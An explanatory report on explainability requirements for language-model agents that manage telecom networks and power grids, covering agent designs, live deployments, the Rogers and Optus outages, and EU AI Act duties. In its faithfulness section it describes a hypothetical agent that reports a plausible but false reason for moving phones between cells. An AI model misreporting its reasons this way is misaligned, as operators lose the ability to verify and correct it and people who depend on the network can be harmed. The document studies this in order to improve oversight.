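# Explainability requirements for large language models that run critical networks

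## How language models run networks, and what counts as an explanation

Explainability requirements oblige the people who build or run an automated system to give reasons for its decisions. They now concern large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because companies have begun to let these models monitor and reconfigure critical networks, meaning those whose failure endangers people or the economy, mainly telecom networks and power grids. A network company owns or runs such a network. The operator is the person on duty who supervises it, although the trade press often uses the word for the company. The operator must approve what a model proposes, overrule it, or answer for it afterwards.

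On its own, a language model only produces text. It is trained on a very large body of writing to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. It becomes part of an agent when the software around it lets it plan several steps, call other programs (its tools) and act on what they return. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 185 papers, standards and other records and found that the safeguards around such agents mostly do not grow as fast as the powers companies give them. The evidence is fairly strong for agents that read and diagnose, but it gets weaker as agents come closer to changing settings.

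### From a request to a report

Suppose an operator in a mobile network's control room types, "Keep video calls usable around the Christmas market on Saturday evening, and do not touch emergency calls." The example is invented, but the steps that follow have counterparts in published designs or live systems. Network engineers call such a request an intent, meaning a goal in ordinary or formal language that the agent must turn into network settings. The IETF's *Intent-Based Networking* (RFC 9315) sets out the vocabulary. Clemm, Ciavaglia and colleagues (2022) wrote it because the industry used "intent" loosely and confused it with "policy". It has informational status, so nobody is required to follow it. They divide the work into fulfilment and assurance. Fulfilment means taking the intent in, translating it and orchestrating the changes. Assurance means monitoring the network afterwards,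 assessing whether it still complies with the intent, acting if it does not, and reporting back.

The agent first has to find out how the network is set up, which involves too much detail for the person typing the request to supply. *An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control* (Lin, Zhou and Yu, 2025) reports that a simple switch has over 150 configurable parameters and a modest network of eight switches has more than 1,000. The prototype it describes therefore keeps configuration and topology files in a searchable store, converts both the files and the request into lists of numbers, and fetches the files whose numbers are closest to the request's. In the paper's experiments, the final configuration depended heavily on what this search returned. A similarity search can fetch the wrong file, in which case the agent may reason correctly about the wrong part of the network.

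Next the agent writes the settings. Equipment makers use different configuration languages, and similar settings can have different meanings. When an engineer steers traffic by colour-coding links, Juniper equipment accepts a link with any of the included colours, while Cisco's equivalent setting requires all of them. Lin and colleagues avoid this problem by having a second language model write the settings in YANG, a vendor-neutral format that conventional software can translate for each make of equipment. A verifier checks for missing fields, wrong data types and values out of range. The agent revises its draft in response, and the user then reviews the result, partly because a draft can pass the verifier and still serve the wrong goal.

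The change then goes live. Bilal and colleagues would send every such change through policy checks, tests of properties that must always hold, and a canary rollout, which applies the change to a small part of the network first and reverses it if readings are bad. Afterwards the agent compares performance figures, such as the share of dropped calls near the market, with the intent and reports to the operator.

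Deutsche Telekom runs a similar live agent, the RAN Guardian Agent, which uses Google's Gemini 2.5 model. In the company's launch statement of November 2025, Geelen describes its three components. The first searches public sources such as online directories and social media for upcoming events and estimates their size. The second assesses whether nearby antennas can handle the expected traffic, monitors the load in real time and recommends measures. The third carries out those measures by reallocating resources or adjusting configurations, and documents its actions and their outcomes.

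The loop is the same on a power grid, with physical laws as an extra constraint. An operator asks whether the grid would survive the loss of a particular line. The model interprets the question and calls a power-flow program, which computes voltages and line loadings. Another program compares these with the permitted limits, and the model writes up the result. In *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) make this division of labour a design rule, under which no number reaches the operator unless a trusted tool produced it and it passed an explicit check. If the check fails, the agent gets a limited number of retries and then returns a failure message. They want the rule because a language model can write a fluent report on a generation schedule that breaks the grid's limits, and nothing in the text would reveal the error.

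### Control loops and levels of autonomy

The time an agent has for all this depends on which part of the network it works on. The radio access network, or RAN, links phones to the rest of a mobile network through antennas, radios and the computers that run them. The O-RAN Alliance, an industry body, writes specifications that let companies mix RAN equipment from different makers. ETSI (2026), the European telecom standards body, publishes the architecture specification, which defines two software controllers. The non-real-time controller hosts management and automation applications called rApps. The near-real-time controller hosts xApps, which control or guide the radio equipment more directly. The A1 interface carries guidance from the slower controller to the faster one.

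Polese's *Understanding O-RAN* gives the time scales of the two controllers. The scheduler runs beneath both, in the base station, and decides from moment to moment which phone gets which share of the radio channel.

| Loop | Usual duration | Where it runs | Place for a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | under 10 ms | scheduler in the base station | none; far too fast |
| Near-real-time | 10 ms to 1 s | near-real-time controller, xApps | indirect, through policies from above |
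| Non-real-time | over 1 s | non-real-time controller, rApps | direct |

The time boundaries between the control loops are approximate. In version 4.0 of its architecture description, the O-RAN Alliance made execution times depend on the use case and accepted that the two controllers' loops may overlap. The scheduler, however, must always finish in under 10 milliseconds, according to Parallel Wireless' *An Overview of O-RAN Architecture*.

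Language models respond too slowly to work outside the slow loop. *Agentic AI in Telecoms*, by Volt Active Data, which sells real-time data software, lists slow model responses as a structural barrier to any enforcement that must happen within a second. In *6G Needs Agents*, Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah (2026) tested a range of models on a benchmark for future mobile networks and similarly found that no single model met the needs for speed, throughput and accuracy at once. They propose adding a reasoning layer of agents above the conventional network functions, which would still follow fixed rules. They present this as a direction for research, and no standard includes it yet.

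An agent in the slow loop can still direct the fast loops by setting their policies. A policy that stays in force for one minute governs at least 6,000 rounds of a scheduler that completes each round in under 10 milliseconds. An operator can ask for the reasons behind the policy, but there are too many rounds for anyone to read the reasons for each one.

The industry rates network autonomy on a scale from level 0, where people do everything, to level 5, where the network runs itself. The current target is level 4, which Ferrag and colleagues describe as an end-to-end closed loop in which the system perceives, analyses, decides and executes. An operator can learn rather little about a given agent from its level. Bilal and colleagues have a more practical ladder, where each rung specifies which tools an agent may read with, which it may write with, and which checks it cannot bypass. The bottom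 rung is a read-only assistant that retrieves and summarises. Further up, agents suggest queries and hypotheses, and above that they draft changes and run safety checks on them. At the top, a closed-loop controller continuously applies changes and verifies the results. Because the ladder separates drafting changes from applying them, a company can let an agent draft a change without giving it the means to apply it.

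### What was live by late 2026

Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian is the clearest case of a language-model agent that changes a live mobile network. Geelen, in *Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience*, reports that it triggered over 100 remediation actions by itself at Christmas markets in its first month. In the Carnival season of February 2026, it identified around 130 events served by 611 mobile sites. It checked all the sites for problems in advance and adjusted the five that reached peak load. Nearly all of its work that season was therefore monitoring, and it changed settings at fewer than 1% of the sites. The company's figures count the agent's actions but don't show how many were correct, which an operator would want to know.

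The same company plans a wider system, MINDR, which will cover the whole network, while RAN Guardian covers only the radio part. In early 2026 the company expected MINDR's first production releases later that year. In TelecomTV's *Deutsche Telekom outlines rapid progress towards being AI native*, the company's Ahmed Hafez describes a human team that verifies and reviews the agents' actions, and says the company is happy to let the agents decide for most actions. Tomás (2026), in *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation*, reported in October that the company would keep human approval for critical changes. How much protection that gives depends on which changes the company counts as critical.

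Other network companies have gone less far. The Australian company Telstra (2026) demonstrated, as a proof of concept, an agent that detected and resolved an unplanned outage in a live telecom cloud environment. In Fierce Network's *Telstra says network automation is something telcos 'have to earn'*, the Telstra executive Regan Ireland describes automating low-risk, repeatable tasks while people remain accountable for policy and risk. TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (31 Oct-6 Nov 2026)* (2026) reports that Verizon will deploy Ericsson's controller for rApps across the United States, after using it for an in-house rApp that removes manual work from handovers between radio technologies. An rApp can be conventional software, so this rollout would allow Verizon to use a language model but is not evidence that it does.

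Industry-wide counts of telecom companies using AI agents differ widely. The finding in PYMNTS's *More Than Half of Telecoms Run AI Agents in Production* comes from Google Cloud, which sells the technology. By contrast, TelecomTV assessed 56 telecom companies for the AI-Native Telco Index, and nine ranked as frontrunners, with "AI Vanguard" status (Le Maistre, 2026, *New report identifies the AI-native telco frontrunners*). The index showed few genuinely agentic systems in production anywhere (Pearce, 2026, *Deploying agentic AI in live networks*). *Agentic AI in telecoms* (Okeleke, 2026) also concluded in August that most telecom companies were still piloting.

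Much of the gap probably comes from differences in what each party counts as an agent and where it looks for them. Volt Active Data places most live deployments in customer care, where a poor judgement does less damage than in network operations. STL Partners' *Agentic AI in telecoms* goes further and reports live agents only in areas such as billing and field maintenance. RAN Guardian is one of the few counterexamples.

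Work on power grids is further behind. Rojas and colleagues write that agents have barely been applied to engineering work that requires verified physical computation, and their results come from case studies. In one, an agent tried to repair grid configurations that violated operating limits after the loss of a component. It fixed 17 of 39 and cut total violations by 52.3%, which is useful to an engineer but a poor result for an agent acting alone.

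### Explanation, faithfulness and plausibility

Geelen writes that MINDR will support "explainable remediation" but does not define "explainable". In the sense that matters to an operator, an explanation is information that answers a person's question about why a system made a decision. Its faithfulness is how closely it matches what drove the decision. Its plausibility is how convincing it sounds, whether or not it is faithful.

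In the Christmas market example, the agent moves phones at seven in the evening from cell A, which covers the square, to the neighbouring cell B. It reports that load on cell A had reached 92% and that it moved users to protect video calls. The load figure is correct, and a good engineer might have done the same. But if the change was driven by an old instruction in the agent's store of documents to shift users to cell B at every market, the agent would make the same move if it got the same request with cell A at 30% load. The reason it gave would then be false.

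The operator who believed the report expects the agent to leave cell A alone on a quiet evening, but on the next one the agent adds load to cell B anyway. If cell B also serves a hospital, the error affects people there who were nowhere near the market.

Rojas and colleagues write the agent's response as *y* = *H*(*x*, *c*, *z*), where *x* is the request, *c* is context such as retrieved documents and memory, *z* is the output of the tools, and *H* is the agent. In these terms, the report attributed the response to *z*, the load reading, when *c*, the old instruction, had caused it. An operator cannot see this from *y* alone and has to change *z*, hold everything else fixed, and check whether *y* changes.

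Conventional safeguards would let this case through. A deterministic check, meaning a test by ordinary software that gives the same result every time, can confirm that cell B has room and that the new settings are valid, both of which were true. But the check examines only the change, so it would not detect the false statement about the agent.

Reading the output carefully does not help much either. Rojas and colleagues note that a language model has no built-in way to tell numbers that a solver computed from numbers that it generated as text, and that it presents both equally fluently. An operator who doubts a number can at least run the solver again. Checking a reason takes more work, because the operator has to run the agent again under altered conditions.

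Lin and colleagues follow a common design by displaying all of their agent's intermediate messages in plain language, so that the user can "monitor the agent's reasoning". The model writes these messages, as it does a reasoning trace (the text before its answer), and either may or may not match what drove the decision. A decision record, which stores the inputs, tool calls, checks, approvals and actions belonging to one decision, is more reliable evidence of what happened. In the market example, it would show that the agent had retrieved both the load reading and the old instruction, but not which of them influenced the decision.

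A faithful explanation can also be valuable because it is unconvincing. If the agent had reported that it was following an old instruction to use cell B at markets, most operators would have stopped the change and checked the instruction.

### The agent and the models it calls

Some of an agent's tools are models that also need explaining. Suppose the agent decided to move users because a forecasting program predicted a surge at eight o'clock. Established techniques such as feature attribution can explain the forecast by scoring how much each input, such as last year's traffic or the weather, contributed to it. These scores do not show why the agent consulted that forecaster, whether it read the result correctly, or why it chose to move users when it could have added capacity. If the supplier presents only a chart of the scores, the operator has to approve the move without being given a reason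 for it.

When an agent uses a power-flow program, the program itself needs little explanation, because it solves known equations and any engineer can repeat the calculation. The agent's choices still need explaining, including which line to remove from the model, what demand to assume, and which remedy to try first. A report can reproduce the program's figures exactly and still misstate why the agent chose to run that study.

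The two questions become one when the language model does the forecasting itself. Rojas and colleagues describe research that uses language models directly to predict wind power, electricity demand and the occupancy of electric car charging stations. The same model can then produce both the forecast and its justification, and the operator has no separate calculation to repeat.

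## Which decisions need reasons, and why operators need them

Operators would not have time to read reasons for every decision an agent makes, so a network company has to choose which decisions the agent should explain. The choice depends on how people use the explanations. They use them to approve or override changes, find the causes of faults, answer to regulators and customers, and stay skilled at running the network without the agent.

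### Four uses of an explanation

Before a change, the operator on duty asks whether it will achieve its goal without harming anything else. The operator may have weeks to find out for a planned upgrade, but only minutes after the loss of a power line. Bilal and colleagues propose that the operator review a bundle of documents instead of a chat transcript. The bundle contains the exact change, the conditions it depends on, the results of the checks, the plans for rolling it out and reversing it, and links to the evidence. GridOptions, a power-grid tool, instead shows evidence for and against several options, so the operator does more than accept or reject a single recommendation. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of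 a power transmission company.

When something breaks, the engineers handling the incident ask what changed and whether that change caused the failure. They need a first answer within minutes, because they cannot safely undo a change they have not identified. If an agent made the change, they must explain both what failed in the network and why the agent acted as it did. Bilal and colleagues warn of "narrative drift", where a diagnosis reads well but has little connection to the system. They propose that the agent keep competing hypotheses open and run at least one test that could refute its leading hypothesis before making any change with a wide reach. They also suggest pairing the agent with a conventional causal model, which links symptoms to possible causes through the network's layout and the order of events. The language model then only has to describe the path from cause to symptom,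 and an engineer can check each link.

After an outage, regulators, emergency services and customers ask what happened, whom it affected and why the company let it happen. The first two questions are urgent. In the United States, a phone company must notify emergency call centres within 30 minutes of discovering an outage that may affect their calls. The third question can stay open for years. In July 2026, the Australian communications regulator took Optus Mobile to court over an outage ten months earlier that had cut people off from Triple Zero, the national emergency number (ACMA, 2026). The regulator alleges 1,005 breaches, each with a maximum penalty of 250,000 Australian dollars. The allegations concern whether calls got through, so explaining the engineers' reasoning would probably not answer them.

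Reasons matter more for preventing the next outage, but the public record on Optus contains few. In her independent review for the company's board, Kerry Schott found that engineers at the contractor Nokia had picked an outdated procedure "for reasons that are unclear". Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025) criticised the review for listing ten mistakes without asking why each choice had made sense at the time. Investigators would have the same problem if an agent had picked the procedure and nobody had recorded its reasons. Pearce's *Autonomous networks are one thing* (2026) asks how much autonomy a network company can safely give an agent if the company cannot prove what the agent did, why, and whether it stayed within its limits.

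Operators also need explanations so that they remain able to take over from the agent. The operator or a trainer asks, "What would I do in this situation, and how would the network react?" The answer can wait for a quiet shift, but it has to come before the agent fails. Leyli-abadi and colleagues, who studied power grids, railways and air traffic control, list what an operator has to know: how the network behaves, what the AI can and cannot do, the operator's own strengths and weaknesses, and how colleagues' decisions affect one another. An interface can help operators learn this by explaining its advice, letting them explore alternatives, requiring them to contribute some of the reasoning, or showing them patterns in their own past decisions. The framework is conceptual, so it describes what to design for but does not show how well any design works.

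### The Rogers outage of July 2022

On 8 July 2022, a planned upgrade at the Canadian company Rogers took down its mobile and fixed networks for about a day and cut off more than 12 million customers. Staff, not a language-model agent, made the change. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024) details the investigation commissioned by the CRTC, Canada's telecom regulator.

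The upgrade had seven phases. During the sixth, at 4:43 a.m., staff cleaning up the configuration files deleted a filter from the distribution routers, which feed traffic into the core of the network. Without the filter, these routers flooded the core routers with internet routing data. The core routers had no limit on how much they would accept, so they ran out of memory and processing power and crashed. The first failures came within two minutes.

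Rogers first rated the project as high risk, but its risk algorithm counted earlier successes in a project's favour, and by the sixth phase the rating had fallen to "Low". Because of that rating, nobody had to examine the change more closely, seek approval from a higher level or test it in a laboratory.

An approver who asked why staff were deleting the filter would have heard that they were tidying up, which was true but unhelpful. The approver needed to know what the filter did, and that the core routers had no protection without it. The approver also needed to know that mobile calls, home internet and emergency calls all depended on the same core, that the rating reflected the success of earlier, different changes, and how staff would undo the deletion. Their remote access ran over the network they were changing, and Rogers had not set up the routers to return to their old settings automatically.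 All these facts were available before 4:43, and a company could require an agent to state each of them.

The aftermath shows why the other uses matter. Staff could not read the error logs at first and took about 14 hours to find the cause. Rogers had made several changes that night, and the incident team suspected two of them. The team concentrated on the core routers, although the flood was coming from the distribution routers. Rogers took nearly four hours to notify the companies that run the emergency call network, and over six and a half to notify the CRTC. The regulator later began requiring notice of outages within two hours, according to Global News. An agent that depended on the same network would also have been unreachable, so staff would have had to diagnose the failure without it.

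### If the action passes its checks, why explain it?

The approver at Rogers needed to know the motive for the deletion, but everything else they needed was a fact about the network. One could therefore object that a company should check what an agent does and ignore why. An agent can give a plausible but false reason, and how persuasive the reason is does not affect the result of a deterministic check.

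Checks also catch many problems. In one experiment by Lin and colleagues, only a third of the configurations that the language model wrote had valid syntax. The verifier corrected 87.5% of the faulty ones within five rounds, raising the valid share to about 92%. *Bridging Language Models and Formal Methods for Intent-Driven Optical Network Design* (2025) describes a request to connect 15 sites across the continental United States with delays below a millisecond. Light in optical fibre travels only about 200 kilometres in that time. A formal solver proved the request impossible, so the operator does not need the agent's opinion on whether it can be met.

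Some designs therefore withhold the agent's explanations from whatever evaluates its work. *Config But Verify! ReGeNet* (2026) gives its evaluator the network before and after a change, plus a scoring key, but not the explanations from the agents that made the change. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues more generally that explanations improve the decisions people make with AI advice only if they let people verify the advice, and that most explanations do not. Even a faithful account of the model's reasoning doesn't seem to help people judge a single case, although it may help engineers debug the model.

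That argument is persuasive for approvals, but it does not apply to the other uses of explanations, since the paper explicitly sets debugging and auditing aside. A check is better than an explanation if the rules capture everything the operator cares about, but they rarely do. Bilal and colleagues point out that even a sound check guarantees only the properties that someone has modelled. Requests in ordinary language tend to leave out things that experienced people take for granted, such as how much disruption is acceptable, when work may take place, and whether a route through a firewall is compulsory or merely preferred.

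They give a precise test for when this matters. Let *S* be the set of changes that pass every check. The request is ambiguous if *S* contains two changes, Δ₁ and Δ₂, such that

Path(Δ₁, *s*, *c*) ≠ Path(Δ₂, *s*, *c*)

for some starting point *s* and some class of traffic *c*. In words, both changes pass, but they send some of the traffic different ways. Suppose an operator asks an agent to move a hospital's traffic off a congested link. A northern and a southern route both have room, and both pass. The operator knows that a construction crew will be digging next to the southern cable tomorrow, which no check covers. Bilal and colleagues would have the agent ask which route to use. If it chooses the southern one without asking, the operator can still catch the problem, provided the explanation states that the agent assumed both routes were equally safe.

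A check can also repeat the agent's misunderstanding, because a model usually has to translate a plain-language request into formal rules before the request can be tested. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed 38 studies and found that these translations are mostly well formed but often wrong in meaning, so checks built on them risk false assurance. If a model misreads the request, it can write both the wrong change and a test that the wrong change passes. *Bridging Language Models and Formal Methods* reports that the model in its own system sometimes drops a constraint when the wording is ambiguous. The paper treats this as manageable, but the solver cannot test the dropped constraint.

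Using a second language model as the checker does not remove the problem. *Config But Verify! ReGeNet* uses a language model, GPT-4o, as its evaluator. *NetInspector* (2026) found that language models frequently miss violations when they have to trace the network's layout, work out which group a device belongs to, or compare a request with capacity limits. Simulation with a digital twin, a virtual copy of the network that follows its current state, can predict the effect of a change. However, *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) notes that it does not settle whether the change should go ahead under present conditions.

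The Optus outage is a real case of a condition that nobody checked, and here, too, people made the decisions. TelSoc's *News and Events* reports that an engineer had a firewall isolated as a precaution before an upgrade, although six earlier upgrades of the same kind had gone ahead without this step. Nobody diverted the traffic first. Ordinary calls soon switched to another path, so a test of ordinary calling would have passed. Emergency calls did not switch, and only 150 of 605 attempts connected. Michael West Media's *‘Mistakes, gaps’ during deadly Optus triple-zero outage* (2025) reports two deaths related to failed calls.

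A demand for reasons might have helped if someone had asked why this firewall needed isolating when the others had not, and what would happen to each type of call. But three peer reviews of the procedure also failed to catch the missing diversion, so having people read a document does not guarantee that they will find its errors.

Companies should therefore check the action and use the explanation for what the check cannot cover: how the agent understood the request, which constraints it applied, and what it assumed. Bilal and colleagues would keep the operator's clarifications in an intent record, but their proposed review bundle has no separate entry for the agent's understanding of the request. An approver should see both the clarifications and the agent's understanding. The operator can verify a statement of that understanding almost at once, because the operator knows what they wanted.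 The statement therefore meets the standard that *In Search of Verifiability* sets, as long as it matches what the agent acted on.

### Decisions too fast to read

An operator cannot approve a decision that must be made in less than a second, however good the explanation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) surveys controllers that work at this speed inside mobile networks. Many use deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest total reward. These controllers do not produce reasons in words, but the engineers who built them can, because they set the limits on the controllers' actions and chose the reward, including how much a dropped call counts against a unit of saved energy.

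Operators should ask for those reasons before the controller goes live. If a language-model agent sets policies for the controller, it should likewise explain in advance which goal it put first, what limits it set and when the policy expires. Reviewers can later check whether the policy accounts for a sample of the controller's actions, or for the moments when service got worse. Power engineers have long treated protection relays this way. A relay disconnects a faulty line in a fraction of a second without anyone's approval, but engineers justify its settings in advance and study the records after it trips.

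A policy can also stop making sense because something else changed. Lu and colleagues note that applications from different developers may act on the same radio resources and work against each other. Belter and Głąbowski describe two controllers that are each reasonable alone but conflict, because one uses more resources to raise data speeds while the other withdraws resources to save energy. Existing remedies in open radio networks mostly follow fixed rules, and some reverse a setting only after performance has dropped. Belter and Głąbowski propose recording the assumptions behind each decision and monitoring whether they still hold. If an agent's policy moves phones to cell B on the assumption that cell B is on, and an energy-saving program then switches cell B off, the decision should be reopened. They have an initial formal model but list experimental evaluation as an open problem.

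### Sorting decisions by reversibility, reach and time

Bilal and colleagues propose a score for the risk of a change Δ:

Risk(Δ) = α · Blast(Δ) + β · Novelty(Δ) + γ · (1 − Coverage(Δ))

Blast estimates how much of the network the change could affect. Novelty measures how far the change departs from patterns known to be safe, and Coverage measures how thoroughly tests check the settings it touches. The weights α, β and γ determine how much each term counts. An agent may apply a change itself only if the change passes its checks and the score is below the threshold for that agent's level of autonomy. The Rogers deletion would have scored badly on Blast, because the whole country depended on the core, and on Coverage, because nobody had to test the deletion.

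The score omits two things that matter for explanations: how hard the change is to undo, which Bilal and colleagues handle through separate rollback rules, and how long the operator has to decide. A simpler scheme for choosing explanations uses reach and reversibility to determine how much the agent has to explain, and the time available to determine when it has to do so.

| Decision | Can staff undo it? | Reach | Time to decide | Reasons to require |
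|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move phones between two cells at a Christmas market | yes, within minutes | one neighbourhood | minutes to hours | one or two sentences on the goal and assumptions; review afterwards |
| Delete a routing filter in the core network | perhaps not, if the failure cuts off remote access | the whole country | days to weeks | full reasons before approval, including what the filter does, what tests covered and how to restore it |
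| Relieve an overloaded power line after another has failed | the switching, yes; a resulting blackout, no | a region | minutes | a few options worked out in advance, with brief evidence for and against each |
| Adjust handovers between cells in under a second | yes, each one | a few phones at a time, a city in total | none | reasons for the policy before it takes effect; samples afterwards |

The power line is the hardest of these cases, because much is at stake and operators have little time to read. The agent has to do most of its explaining before the emergency, when operators can study the options and question the assumptions. During the emergency, it should add only what has changed since. If nobody can prepare the options in advance, the company has good reason not to let the agent act.

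A decision can also move from one row to another. If cell B serves a hospital, moving phones to it is no longer a minor adjustment, and the operator should see the reasons first. A company therefore has to rate each change separately, including those within a larger project, and it should not let the agent rate its own changes. Nokia rated the Optus firewall work as both urgent and "no impact", which let it bypass a deeper engineering review.

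Even when conventional software assigns the risk rating, the approver has to see how it was reached. Rogers' algorithm rated the risk "Low" because earlier phases had succeeded. One line giving that reason would have shown the approver that the rating did not reflect the deletion itself.

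## What laws and standards require

The European Union's AI Act is a binding law that determines whether a network company must be able to explain what its agents do. Its strictest duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include some AI in critical infrastructure. Those duties start on 2 December 2027, but they will probably apply to few of the agents that telecom companies run today, because the European Commission reads the critical-infrastructure category narrowly. American and United Nations bodies have published voluntary guidance on the subject.

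### Duties for high-risk systems

The Act distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. According to the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), putting a system into service includes building it for one's own use. A network company that builds an agent on a purchased language model and runs it under its own name is therefore both provider and deployer. The Act uses "operator" for all these companies, not for the person in the control room, whom it describes as someone to whom the deployer assigns human oversight.

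Article 13 of the EU AI Act comes closest to an explainability requirement. The provider must design a high-risk system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply correct and clear instructions that cover the system's purpose, tested accuracy, known risks and oversight measures. "Where applicable", the instructions must describe the system's technical capabilities for providing information that helps explain its output. A provider whose system has no such capabilities could argue that this item does not apply.

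An operator can interpret an output without knowing its cause. In the Christmas market example, an operator could understand what moving phones to cell B would do and still believe the agent's false reason for it. Article 13 does not mention faithfulness. It requires the instructions to be correct, but the provider writes them before the agent makes any decisions. The duty to state the system's limitations is more useful here. If a provider knows that its agent's reports can misstate the reasons for a change, that is a limitation that anyone who approves changes needs to know about.

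*Article 14* requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. On a network, reversing and stopping both need planning. Rogers staff could not reverse their deletion remotely because it had cut off their access. Stopping an agent between two steps of a change may leave the network half reconfigured, so the provider has to work out beforehand which states are safe.

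The same article requires oversight in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context, but it does not require anyone to approve an agent's actions in advance. The Act requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd.

Article 14 also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of mentioning this bias explicitly. The provider only has to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency, so it could argue that an on-screen warning is enough, whether or not the warning changes how often operators approve bad proposals.

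Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs have to help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists the minimum contents of logs for remote biometric identification, including the input data that led to a match and the people who verified it. It has no such list for critical infrastructure. A provider could therefore log every command an agent issued but not the documents it retrieved, and claim to have complied.

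*Article 26* covers the deployer, here the network company, which must follow the system's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the company has reason to believe that the system presents a risk, it must suspend the system's use. It must also ensure that the input data under its control are relevant to the system's purpose. The Act defines input data as the data on which a system bases its output, which seems to include the documents an agent retrieves. If so, the old instruction in the Christmas market example would be the network company's responsibility.

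The company must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The Australian regulator took Optus to court ten months after its outage. A company that kept its logs for only six months could have deleted them by then, unless another law required it to keep them.

Article 26 requires the company to inform the provider immediately after a serious incident, and then the authorities. A disruption of critical infrastructure counts as a serious incident only if it is irreversible. Rogers restored its networks after about a day, so a similar failure caused by an agent might not qualify on that ground, though any incident that leads to a death does qualify.

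Customers have no comparable right to an explanation. Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" when a company bases a decision on a high-risk system and the decision significantly affects them. However, it excludes systems in point 2 of Annex III, which covers critical infrastructure. If an agent overloaded cell B and a hospital lost coverage, the patients could not use this right to find out why. For critical networks, the Act's information duties serve the network company, its staff and the authorities.

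### The delay to December 2027

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. For the systems listed in Annex III, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

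Many agents will be exempt for longer. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system that is on the market before that date must comply only if it is substantially modified afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are not modified. Suppliers often replace the language model inside an agent. If replacing the model does not count as a substantial modification, a company could install an agent in November 2027 and run it for years without meeting any of these duties.

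### Which systems count as high-risk

Point 2 of Annex III covers AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Under the amended definition that Osborne Clarke reproduces, a component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure endangers them.

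The European Parliament and Council added the sentence about purpose because they thought the old definition risked covering too much. They explain that a system has no safety function if its sole purpose is, for example, to optimise performance, make a service more efficient or assist users. The provider determines the purpose, but under the Act, its sales materials also count. A provider that advertises its agent as a way to prevent blackouts could hardly claim that the agent is only meant to save money.

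The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give a narrower reading. They were published on 19 May, more than three months after the deadline in *Article 6*, and the consultation ran until 23 June (McCann FitzGerald, *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*). The Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December. Even a final version would not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively (general chapter, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI*, 2026). The Commission also plans separate guidelines on the duties themselves, which may clarify what it means to "interpret" an output.

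In the chapter on critical infrastructure, the Commission counts a system as a safety component only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure against risks that would injure people or damage property. Qualifying functions include detecting dangerous conditions, preventing or limiting harm, and supervising another safety system. The Commission excludes systems that only inform, organise or optimise, and those that serve only cybersecurity.

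This reading fits power grids better than telecom networks. An overloaded power line can overheat and damage equipment. When a phone network fails, the equipment usually survives, and people come to harm because they cannot call for help. Neither the Rogers outage nor the deadly Optus outage began with physical damage, so an agent that caused a similar outage could fall outside the Commission's reading. That is hard to reconcile with the reason the Commission cites for the category, which is that a failure could endanger lives on a large scale and disrupt social and economic life.

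The Act's wording supports a broader reading because the definition still includes components whose failure endangers people. Orrick also reads the amended law this way. The exclusion therefore fairly clearly covers an agent that only tunes performance, but it is much less certain to cover one that could cut off emergency calls by mistake.

The Commission adds the condition that an EU member state must have identified the company using the system as a critical entity under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, a 2022 law on protecting essential services. The same agent can therefore be high-risk at one network company but not at its competitor. A company does not have to tell its suppliers that a state has identified it. It can instead demand high-risk compliance in its contracts, as can companies that no state has identified.

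Companies cannot avoid the high-risk category just by having a person approve the agent's actions. The Commission reasons that the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so oversight cannot also exempt them. Splitting an agent into modules does not avoid the category either. The Commission assesses linked modules as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, and it explicitly mentions agentic systems.

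The Commission would consider whether an independent backup system protects the infrastructure and could prevent the harm. This might exempt many systems on a power grid, since protection relays work regardless of what an agent does. Article 6 also exempts some listed systems that perform only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks. McCann FitzGerald expects this exemption to matter little for infrastructure, because a system that directly protects a network by definition does more than such tasks.

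AI inside radio equipment may be high-risk by another route, under EU product law. The duties for that group apply from 2 August 2028.

### Five systems under the draft guidelines

The table applies the Commission's draft to five systems, each assumed to belong to a company that a member state has identified as critical.

| System | Likely classification | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that optimises a mobile network | not high-risk | a mistake could cut off emergency calls |
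| Agent that manages trouble tickets | not high-risk | it may also carry out the repair |
| Load forecaster for a telecom network or power grid | not high-risk | another agent may act on the forecast automatically |
| Anomaly detector for a power grid | unclear | the Commission's examples conflict |
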